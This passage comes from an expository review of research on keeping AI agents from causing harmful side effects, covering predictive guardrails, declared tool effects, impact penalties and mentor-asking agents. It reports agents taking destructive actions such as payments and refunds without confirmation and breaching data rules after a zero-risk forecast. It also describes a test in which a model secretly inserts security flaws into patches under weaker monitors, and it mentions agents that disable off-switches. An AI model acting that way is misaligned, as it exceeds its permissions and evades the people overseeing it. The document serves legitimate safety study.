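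Most of these gains don't concern delayed side effects. Chen and colleagues class all the WASP attacks as short-term risks. They identified 44 tasks in OS-Harm with long-term risks, and the agent already complied in 93.2% of those without any check. SafePred raised this to 100%, a difference of three tasks. A general safety warning in the agent's instructions also raised it to 100%, but the agent then completed almost no tasks.

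SafePred also had help recognizing harm, because Chen and colleagues took its policies from the papers that introduced the two tests. They acknowledge that its predictions are only as good as its policies. One general policy, that every action must serve the user's goal, does not depend on a list of known harms. It caught an attempted code repair that would have corrupted a file, but it would not have caught the merge, which serves the user's goal while harming the support team.

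### What the predictions contribute

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) later examined how much of the benefit comes from prediction. They used SafePred's prediction method and tested four newer agent models in two environments, one with office-style digital tasks and one with simulated household tasks. Agents had no predictor, could consult one if they wished, or had to pass a prediction-based check that could block an action and require a new one. In the main tests, the same language model acted as both agent and predictor.

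Each cell in the table gives the results for no prediction, optional prediction and compulsory checks, in that order. The digital scores run from 0 to 100. The last column gives the percentage of household tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety.

| Agent model | Safety score, digital tasks | Completion score, digital tasks | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
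| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

Compulsory checks made all four agents safer in digital tasks, by 3 to 10 points. In household tasks they helped only Gemini, and the other three agents completed fewer tasks safely than they did with no predictor. The checks also used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a language model processes) in digital tasks and 3.2 times as many in household tasks.

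Giving agents an optional predictor had no consistent effect, partly because they often didn't use it. They consulted it in 25% to 47% of digital tasks and at most 16% of household tasks. Some agents treated a forecast of no risk as permission. One prepared a compliance report, received a risk score of zero and filed the report unchanged. The evaluators recorded a breach of data-access rules. Agents can also foresee some risks without a predictor, which leaves less for it to add. For example, an agent without one switched off an electric fan before cleaning it.

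Zhao and colleagues then tested the predictions alone, using recorded tasks. Their most relevant measure is risk recall, the share of risky actions that a predictor flags, which is the same measure as sensitivity in the chemical tests. For several models, recall was markedly lower for later actions than for the action the agent was proposing, though overall accuracy stayed fairly steady. As with the strong cyclones, misses on rare cases hardly affect overall accuracy.

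This shows that the models are poor at forecasting how a task will proceed, but it is less direct evidence about delayed side effects. To judge a later action, a predictor first has to guess what the agent will do next. Each label also covers only one action, not everything that follows from it. If the support team notices the missing calls a week after a merge, the label belongs to the merge.

### Safety gains from corrupted predictions

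Zhao and colleagues also changed the predictions before the agent or the compulsory check used them. These are some of the results for Qwen3.5-27B on digital tasks.

| What the check used | Safety score | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| The normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| The original verdict with an unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| A reversed verdict and explanation | 90.1 | 13.7 |
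| The result of trying the action in a separate copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The safety score rose even with an unrelated explanation, such as one stating only that the workspace contains several folders. It rose further when the researchers reversed the predictions, so that the check tended to block safe actions and allow risky ones. With reversed predictions, Gemini-3.7-Flash scored a perfect 100 for safety but 4.7 for completion.

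This is probably because the safety score starts high and drops with each violation, so an agent that does very little keeps a high score. Some of a check's benefit may therefore come from interrupting the agent, which requires no foresight.

The predictions still had some value. Four of the five alterations that Zhao and colleagues tried kept the original verdict on whether to allow the action, so the check could still stop actions that were predicted to be risky. The explanations also helped. Without relevant ones, Qwen completed much less and Gemini became less safe. A useful control would block the same share of actions at random. Without one, a higher safety score is weak evidence that a system predicted anything correctly.

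Violations still occurred over the course of the task even when the effects of each individual action were predicted accurately. Qwen's safety score was about the same when each action was first tried in a copy of the environment as it was with the normal predictions.

An agent can still take a dangerous action after a correct warning. In one simulated household task, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The check blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, but the simulation did not allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the prediction mentioned the live strip but scored the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, and the agent poured the water.

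### Declaring what a tool does

The developer of a tool usually knows whether it deletes something, so an agent may not need to learn or predict that. Kovalenko and Redchych, whose small model paid for goods without asking, built EffectWorld, a simulated office in which every tool has a declared effect.

| Declared effect | Meaning | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Calculates without looking at any records | Work out the date of next Friday | Skip it if the answer is already known |
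| Read | Looks at records without changing them | List emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Move an event | Read the record first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Delete an event, send an email | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

Each declaration also specifies which records the tool reads and writes, and whether using it twice has the same result as using it once. A program can then replay an agent's actions and detect every broken rule without a human or a language model to judge them. The program also marks a task as failed if the agent changed anything outside the goal, so the success rate accounts for side effects, at least on the records that the simulation contains. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model changed unrelated records in 10% of the familiar types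 of task.

Training on correct examples raised that model's success rate from 53% to 99% on familiar types of task, from 52% to 81% on a harder set that mixed in unfamiliar requests and irrelevant tools, and from 74% to 83% with the online shop's unfamiliar tools. But the habit of asking before a destructive action carried over only partly.

| Version of the model | Shop tasks completed | Payments, cancellations and refunds without asking |
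|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74% | 7 |
| Trained with effects hidden | 83% | 24 |
| Trained with effects shown and some tools renamed | 84% | 19 |
| Trained with extra examples of declining unsuitable tools | 74% | 64 |

The model's written instructions required it to confirm anything irreversible. But the standard training included only each tool's name, description and inputs, not its declared effect. The destructive tools in the office deleted events and sent emails. The model could fit the examples equally well by learning to ask before using those particular tools or before doing anything irreversible, but only the second habit would help in a shop.

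To test this explanation, Kovalenko and Redchych added the effects to the tool descriptions and gave the tools different names in a third of the office examples. The share of purchases that the model made after asking rose from 32% to 50%, but the drop in unconfirmed actions from 24 to 19 could be due to chance. They think the training needed more variety in the names. That is plausible, but the experiment changed the names and descriptions together, so it can't separate the effects of the two changes.

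Three other small models showed the same pattern. Before training, they took 1, 2 and 2 destructive actions without asking. After training, they took 45, 6 and 39. The numbers before training were low partly because none of the models could then complete more than 14% of the shop tasks.

Because software can read declarations, an ordinary program could refuse to run any tool declared destructive until the user confirms, whatever the model has learned. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, already lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. But Kovalenko and Redchych cite a survey of 98,291 tools that found these labels are common but too coarse to describe what a tool does.

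### What a declaration would reveal about the merge

The address book's developer could declare that merging contacts is destructive and that it reads and writes both entries. The office agent would then have to ask before its first merge, even though the closest past case it can recall is a harmless edit. This improves on recall because the warning doesn't depend on anyone having lost data before.

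The user would see a question such as "Merge these two entries? You can't undo this." Most users would probably say yes, because they want a single entry and don't know about the call history either. A fuller declaration could list call records among the things a merge changes. But the developer can list only what they know about, and the support team may keep its call records in another program that refers to the contact by number.

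A declaration also describes the tool in general, so merging an empty duplicate triggers the same question as merging one with years of calls attached. To tell the two cases apart, the agent has to look up what is attached to each entry.

A declaration also can't show that the agent has picked the right records. In EffectWorld, the model never learned to ask which of two contacts with the same first name the user meant, and when it scheduled meetings, it invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 tasks. Asking for confirmation doesn't necessarily catch this error, because the simulated user approves every proposal it recognizes, including those about the wrong record.

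Declarations can also go out of date, as cases can. If a developer declared archiving an email as a write, the declaration would become wrong once the company began erasing archived mail.

Finally, an action that someone can correct later may still do lasting damage. Changing the shared database's password would count as a write, because an administrator can change it back, so the rule would only require the agent to read the current setting first. Restoring the old password the next morning would reconnect the other programs, but it wouldn't recover any orders they had failed to record overnight.

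## Limiting harm when no past case matches

Developers can declare only the side effects they know about, and a case base includes only harm that somebody noticed. Researchers have proposed two kinds of methods for limiting harm without a list of known side effects. One uses an impact measure, which penalizes an agent for how much its action changes the world or its own future options. The other has the agent recognize unfamiliar situations and ask a person, called a mentor, what to do. Both come mostly from research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward.

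### Charging for lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

The baseline is a state of the world used for comparison, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The number β sets how heavily side effects count. A flat ban on side effects would be too strict, since an agent asked for an omelette has to break eggs. With a suitable β, the agent still breaks the eggs because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty, but it won't break a vase just to save a few seconds by walking through it.

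Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the state after the action, s′ is the baseline, and the sum runs over all |S| possible states x. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. Another version lowers R for each step needed to get from s to x, so the agent also gets a small penalty for changes it can undo.

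Suppose a box stands in a walled room of four-by-four squares. The agent can push the box but not pull it, so to move the box in one direction, the agent has to stand on the opposite side. There are 16 states if we count only the box's position. From any of the four middle squares, the agent can eventually push the box anywhere. A box against a wall can only slide along that wall, and a box in a corner is stuck.

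| Push | Positions within reach without the push | Positions within reach after it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one middle square to another | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| From a middle square to the wall | 16 | 4 | 12/16 = 0.75 |
| Along the wall into the corner | 4 | 1 | 3/16 ≈ 0.19 |

Nobody had to list a box in a corner as a harm. A cruder measure, which checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline, would give both the wall and the corner a penalty of 1, although the corner removes far fewer options. In a similar test by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent could never restore the exact starting position, because pushing the box back left the agent on the other side of it. The crude measure therefore gave every push the maximum penalty, so the agent took the shortest route, which left the box in the corner.

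Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compare goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and charges it for changing how well it could achieve them:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

new reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty / Σ Qᵢ(s, do nothing)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The number λ plays the same role as β.

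In the room with the box, the extra goals might be to have the box in the top left corner, on a particular middle square, or against the bottom wall. If time doesn't matter, each has a value of 1 at the start. Pushing the box against the top wall leaves only the corner goal achievable, so the penalty is 2, or 2/3 after scaling. With λ = 0.67, the default in the tests, this lowers the agent's reward by about 0.45. The agent would still push the box there for a reward of 1 if there were no other way to get it, but it would prefer a harmless route to the same reward.

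The extra goals can be random. In one test, five were enough to prevent the side effect. Turner and colleagues explain that this works because damage tends to interfere with many goals at once, probably including whatever the designers care about. For example, spilled paint hinders every goal that needs a clean factory floor.

Their formula also penalizes gains in the agent's ability to pursue goals. An agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a measure that counts only losses would not penalize this. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also discourage useful changes.

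### What counts as doing nothing

Both formulas depend heavily on the baseline, and an unsuitable baseline can itself cause side effects. The small test worlds included a sushi restaurant and a vase on a conveyor belt.

| Baseline | The agent compares the present state with | Unwanted behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | It takes sushi off the belt so that a customer can't eat it |
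| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | It rescues a vase for a reward, then puts it back on the belt to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Neither of these |

With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both passed all three of Krakovna and colleagues' main tests. Turner and colleagues tested the two methods in five small worlds. Attainable utility with the stepwise baseline passed in all five, while their version of relative reachability, which used the inaction baseline, failed in two.

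Comparing outcomes only one step after an action can miss delayed harm. A minute later, archiving an email looks much the same as leaving it alone, even if the company erases archived mail after thirty days. To catch such harm, the agent can compare two simulated futures in which it does nothing more, one after the action and one without it. Turner and colleagues looked up to nine steps ahead, while Krakovna and colleagues added up the differences over the whole future, giving later steps less weight. Either method can catch the deletion only if the simulation includes the thirty-day rule.

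Doing nothing isn't always a harmless baseline for measuring side effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road with coffee in the car. If the agent stopped steering, the car would crash and the coffee would spill, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee while it drives.

### From small grids to SafeLife

These early worlds were tiny. Wainwright and Eckersley built a harder test, SafeLife, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Disturbing one pattern can cause changes far away. They wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that both impact measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

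In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried to limit side effects using a single extra goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. The agent earned rewards for building or removing certain patterns. The reward did not depend on green cells, so the researchers counted damage to them as side effects.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without the penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
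|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

This was progress for 2020, because the penalty contained no information about green cells and often did not reduce the agent's reward. A simpler penalty, for any difference from the starting state, prevented more side effects in two of the tasks where nothing changed unless the agent acted. When new cells kept appearing, the agent with the simpler penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward.

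The agents in the table played the same eight levels they had trained on. In another experiment on the easiest task, some agents got a new level every time, and every version of the penalty still reduced side effects. A new level is a new combination of familiar cells under unchanged rules, so SafeLife doesn't test the other kinds of novelty. As the researchers raised λ in the same experiment, the agent became more cautious and finally stopped moving.

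### Setting the penalty from observed violations

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust λ while the agent works. The agent proposes several actions and rates the usefulness U of each. A group of overseers, which can be small language models or any other scoring functions, also scores each action. The penalty compares their scores with those for a safe default a₀, such as leaving the decision to someone else:

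Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

The agent takes the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a). It then learns the loss ℓ, which is 1 for a violation and 0 for none, and updates λ:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the violation rate the designer will accept and η is the step size. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.095 and a safe action lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen safe actions cancel the increase from one violation, so λ settles where about one action in 20 is a violation.

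They prove that, after t + 1 actions,

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1)

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ̄ is a value high enough that the agent always chooses the default. The proof works because the default does no harm, so λ can barely rise above λ̄. With λ₀ = 0 and λ̄ = 2, the average after 1,000 actions is at most 5% + 2.1% = 7.1%. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, which makes it unusually robust to a changed world. It requires a default that is always harmless, overseers whose scores distinguish every other action from the default, and a report of every loss.

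In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 software problems. Half the time, it was secretly told to insert a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten overseers running on a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the patches, and the quickest patch served as the default.

| Method | Flawed patches chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
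| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but this is little evidence of the overseers' foresight. A program that randomly chose the patch favoured without a penalty 9% of the time, and the default otherwise, would also have a violation rate of about 5% and would solve about 13.5% of the problems. The method with the penalty solves roughly two more problems in 300. The random program would need to know the 55% rate in advance, though, whereas the calibrated method adjusts by itself. When the researchers raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20% to 80% partway through, the calibrated method's violation rate stayed within about two points of the target.

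The adjustment depends on someone noticing and reporting violations. If an office agent merges two contacts and nobody reports the lost call history, the loss counts as zero and λ falls, so the agent acts less cautiously. Even with perfect reports, λ rises only after the harm, and a target of 5% would permit one destroyed address book in every 20 actions. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

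### The penalty is also a prediction

The main objection to impact measures is that an agent can't calculate the penalty for an action without estimating its effects. In the grid worlds, the researchers supplied much of this knowledge. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of what happens when the agent does nothing, and the planning agents in the 2019 study had perfect models of their worlds. In SafeLife, the agent learned its estimates over 1.1 million steps before the penalty applied. It could destroy green cells during that time without harming anyone.

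Suppose the office agent is about to change the password of the shared database, and its extra goals are to send an invoice, print an order list and edit a document. Each goal now has a value of 0.9. After the change, the programs for invoices and orders can't log in, so the true values are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The penalty should be 1.6, or 0.59 after scaling. But an agent that has only edited documents predicts that all three values will stay at 0.9, so it calculates a penalty of zero. When harm comes through a new mechanism, the agent estimates the penalty by extrapolating from the same records that failed to predict the harm.

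If an agent's model is sound, the agent only has to predict a general loss of options, not the particular harm. For example, an agent that knows that deleting a contact also deletes its attached records can calculate the loss from a merge, even if nobody has listed lost call histories as a harm. This fails in the password case because the agent's model misses the loss entirely.

Another approach is to treat whatever the agent doesn't know as high impact. The program by Krakovna and colleagues does something like this by default, setting R to 0 for any two different states until the agent has seen a way from one to the other. If an action leads to a state the agent has never visited, every other state appears unreachable from there, so the penalty is close to its maximum. Krakovna and colleagues used this default to build up their estimates and didn't test it as a safeguard.

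The same default can hide harm. If the agent has never found a way to reach some state, that state already counts as unreachable, so the agent receives no penalty for losing it. An office agent that has never opened the call log would receive no penalty for destroying it. The agent also has to recognize the new state as new. If its description of the password change records only that some text in a field is different, the state looks familiar.

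Designers could instead assign the maximum penalty to any command the agent has never used. That would stop the first merge, but it would also stop the first use of every harmless command, and it wouldn't stop the agent from changing the password with an ordinary editing command.

A more selective version adds a charge for uncertainty:

cautious penalty = average estimate + k × spread of the estimates

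Suppose five models estimate the penalty for the merge as 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.3, so with k = 2 the agent's total penalty is about 1.0. A higher penalty is sensible when the models disagree. For the password, five models trained on the same document edits would all return zero, so the standard deviation would also be zero. The added penalty helps only if at least one model has information from another source, such as reports of past outages. Overman and Bayati allow an uncertainty estimate as one of the overseers, but the overseers in their main tests were language models that scored each action.

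### Acting only near a known case

A mentor may know things that are missing from the agent's records. Without a mentor's help, an agent can face two untried actions, one leading to lasting success and the other to lasting disaster, and have no way to tell which is which. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

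Asking about everything would make the agent pointless, so it needs a rule for when an earlier answer still applies. Theirs relies on local generalization, the assumption introduced earlier that safety carries over to similar enough situations. Formally, for any situations s and s′:

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × dist(s, s′)

Here m(s) is the action the mentor would take in s, and μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any harm that nobody can repair. The inequality limits how much using the mentor's answer for s′ in situation s can lower that chance. If L is 0.5 and the situations are 0.1 apart, the chance falls by at most 5 percentage points. This bound is similar to the earlier one on prediction error, but it compares two actions in one situation instead of one action in two situations.

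Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. *Propose.* A learning program suggests an action, based on which of its candidate policies have best matched the mentor's answers so far.
2. *Check.* The agent searches its stored answers for the nearest situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. *Ask or act.* If that situation is further away than a set distance ε, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
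4. *Sample.* The agent also asks at random now and then, to keep improving the program that makes the proposals.

The second step makes the rule cautious about new commands. If the mentor has never chosen to merge contacts, no stored answer supports a merge, so the agent always asks the mentor. A toxicologist similarly refuses to predict a chemical's effects when no known chemical is similar enough, but the agent has a mentor who can answer its question.

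Plaut and colleagues prove that, over enough decisions, the agent does almost as well as the mentor and rarely needs to ask. In *T* decisions with *n* features, three quantities shrink roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). They are the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor, the share of decisions it asks about, and its average shortfall in reward. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the factor behaves like this:

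| Features (n) | Factor after a million decisions | Decisions needed to bring the factor down to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 10^8 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 10^12 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 10^44 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 10^84 |

The guarantee is attractive with one or two features but useless in practice with twenty, for the same reason that a case base can't cover twenty features. Plaut and colleagues say that when there are many features, their bounds are barely better than asking every time. They suggest that starting with a stock of recorded answers could considerably reduce the need to ask.

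The result also requires the agent to know a set of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn from examples. The agent must see everything relevant about its situation and measure distances perfectly. The mentor must always be available but doesn't have to be perfect. Under these conditions, the guarantee covers worlds in which mistakes are permanent, and the agent doesn't need to know L.

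### A spot of 3 mm and a spot of 3.1 mm

Plaut and colleagues use medical X-rays to show how local generalization can fail. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot with similar density and position probably carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk rises abruptly above 3 mm, applying advice about the smaller spot to the larger one could be dangerous. As with the shared drive's storage limit, no value of L is then large enough, because spots on either side of the threshold can be arbitrarily close in size.

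They answer that a better description would place the two spots far apart, because the spots aren't medically similar. They add that the agent only needs a tool that measures how far a new situation is from the nearest stored one, not the description itself. That makes the engineering easier, but the tool must still reflect the jump in risk at 3 mm.

The assumption is hard to avoid. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), proves that without it, any agent that asks for help with a vanishing share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor never would.

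The proof divides a line of possible situations into many sections. The mentor gives the same answer in every section except one, and a single wrong action is catastrophic. For a million decisions and 1,000 questions, the proof uses about 32,000 sections. The chance that at least one question falls in the exceptional section is about 3%, but the agent will land there about 32 times. It causes a catastrophe if it acts there as it does everywhere else, or if it wrongly treats another section as the exception.

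Local generalization alone isn't enough either. In another theorem in that paper, this assumption holds but the mentor's answers can follow any pattern. Each mistake is now nearly harmless, because the sections are narrow and risk can change only gradually within them. But the agent makes so many that the risks add up. With the same numbers and L = 1, an agent that guesses wherever it hasn't asked has only about a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe. This is why the 2025 guarantee also requires a learnable set of policies.

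These theorems concern worst cases, and an office is probably more orderly than a line of sections arranged by an adversary. But a new mechanism can still violate the assumption. If the agent's distance measure places a password change close to an ordinary text edit, the agent will treat the mentor's approval of the edit as a reason not to ask about the password change.

### Learning that admits ignorance

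An agent can also decide when to ask by checking whether its hypotheses agree, without measuring distance. In 2008, Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh proposed "knows what it knows" learning. For each input, the learner must either make a prediction or output "I don't know". It may output "I don't know" only a limited number of times, and with high probability all its predictions must be within a set margin of the correct value.

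The simplest learner that can decline to predict starts with a list of possible rules. It makes a prediction only when all the remaining rules give the same answer. Otherwise, it outputs "I don't know", receives the true answer and discards every rule that got it wrong. Each "I don't know" removes at least one rule, so a learner that starts with four rules outputs it at most three times.

Suppose the office agent has one rule that a change is permanent if the command contains "delete", and another that it is permanent if a record no longer exists afterward. Merging two contacts removes a record without a "delete" command, so the rules conflict and the agent asks first, even though the most similar past case is a harmless edit.

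The guarantee holds only if one of the rules is correct. If none of them covers programs that log in with a password, they may all predict that changing the password is harmless. The agent is then confident in a wrong prediction and has no reason to ask.

### Assuming the worst among likely worlds

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that assigns a probability to each model in a very large set of world models and updates the probabilities as it learns. It then takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a set level β, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result among them.

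For instance, the agent might consider three models of the address book.

| Model | Probability | Value of merging | Value of editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A merge keeps everything | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A merge loses the calls | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| A merge corrupts the address book | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.6 |

Averaged across the three models, merging is worth 0.605 and editing 0.6, so an ordinary agent would merge. With β = 0.5, the pessimistic agent considers only the first model and also merges. With β = 0.8, it also considers the second model, where merging is worth only 0.2, so it edits instead.

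Pessimism discourages this agent from trying anything new, so it also has a mentor. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor choose the action if that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. Over time, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero.

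Cohen and Hutter also prove that, for any event in a broad class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will not cause the event unless the mentor has caused it before, with a probability as close to 1 as the designers like. The designers don't have to describe the event to the agent.

Of the approaches here, this one deals most directly with a new mechanism, because it requires no similar case and no measure of distance. For example, one model might describe the true world, while a second is identical until someone changes a password that other programs use, after which everything goes wrong. Until someone changes such a password, no observation can change the models' relative probability. If the second starts out a thousand times less likely than the first, it stays a thousand times less likely, and an agent with a high enough β will keep taking it into account.

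An agent that pessimistic would also have to consider models in which something harmless, such as sending an email on a leap day, leads to disaster, so it would leave many harmless new actions to the mentor. The result also requires the agent's models to include a correct model of the world. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the calculations are intractable in general, and they present the agent as an ideal for practical systems to approximate. They cite a 2003 experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good in a simpler kind of agent.

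### Inaction, questions and mentors without a precedent

An agent that can't predict what an action will do can refuse, ask or go ahead. Suppose that merging two contacts saves 10 minutes, asking a question takes 2 minutes of someone's time, and losing a call history adds 40 hours (2,400 minutes) of work. The table gives the average gain in minutes for two probabilities of harm.

| Choice | 1% chance of harm | 0.1% chance of harm |
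|---|---|---|
| Merge without asking | −14.0 | 7.6 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Ask someone who recognizes every harmful merge | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Ask someone who recognizes one harmful merge in ten | −13.6 | 5.8 |

Asking a knowledgeable mentor is worth the interruption in both columns. When the risk is 1%, asking a mentor who usually misses the problem is hardly better than asking no one, and refusing is the best remaining choice. When the risk is 0.1%, refusing wastes more than seven minutes per merge. To choose well, the agent needs to know roughly how likely harm is, but it doesn't know this for a new mechanism.

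The formal guarantees don't remove this difficulty, because they compare the agent with its mentor. If the office administrator has never changed the database password either, an agent that is nearly as safe as the administrator may still cut off the other programs. Plaut and colleagues (2024) write that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where none exists, it may be better not to use the agent.

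Cohen and Hutter's agent has the mentor choose the action rather than only watch for danger. They note that a mentor who only watches may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the same person would never carry out that sequence. For example, an administrator asked to approve a database password change might say yes without looking up which programs use the database, but might look them up first if given the whole task.

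The agent can also choose whom to ask. For a merge, the support team is a better choice than the user. If declared effects list which records a merge changes, the agent could send its question to the people who depend on those records.
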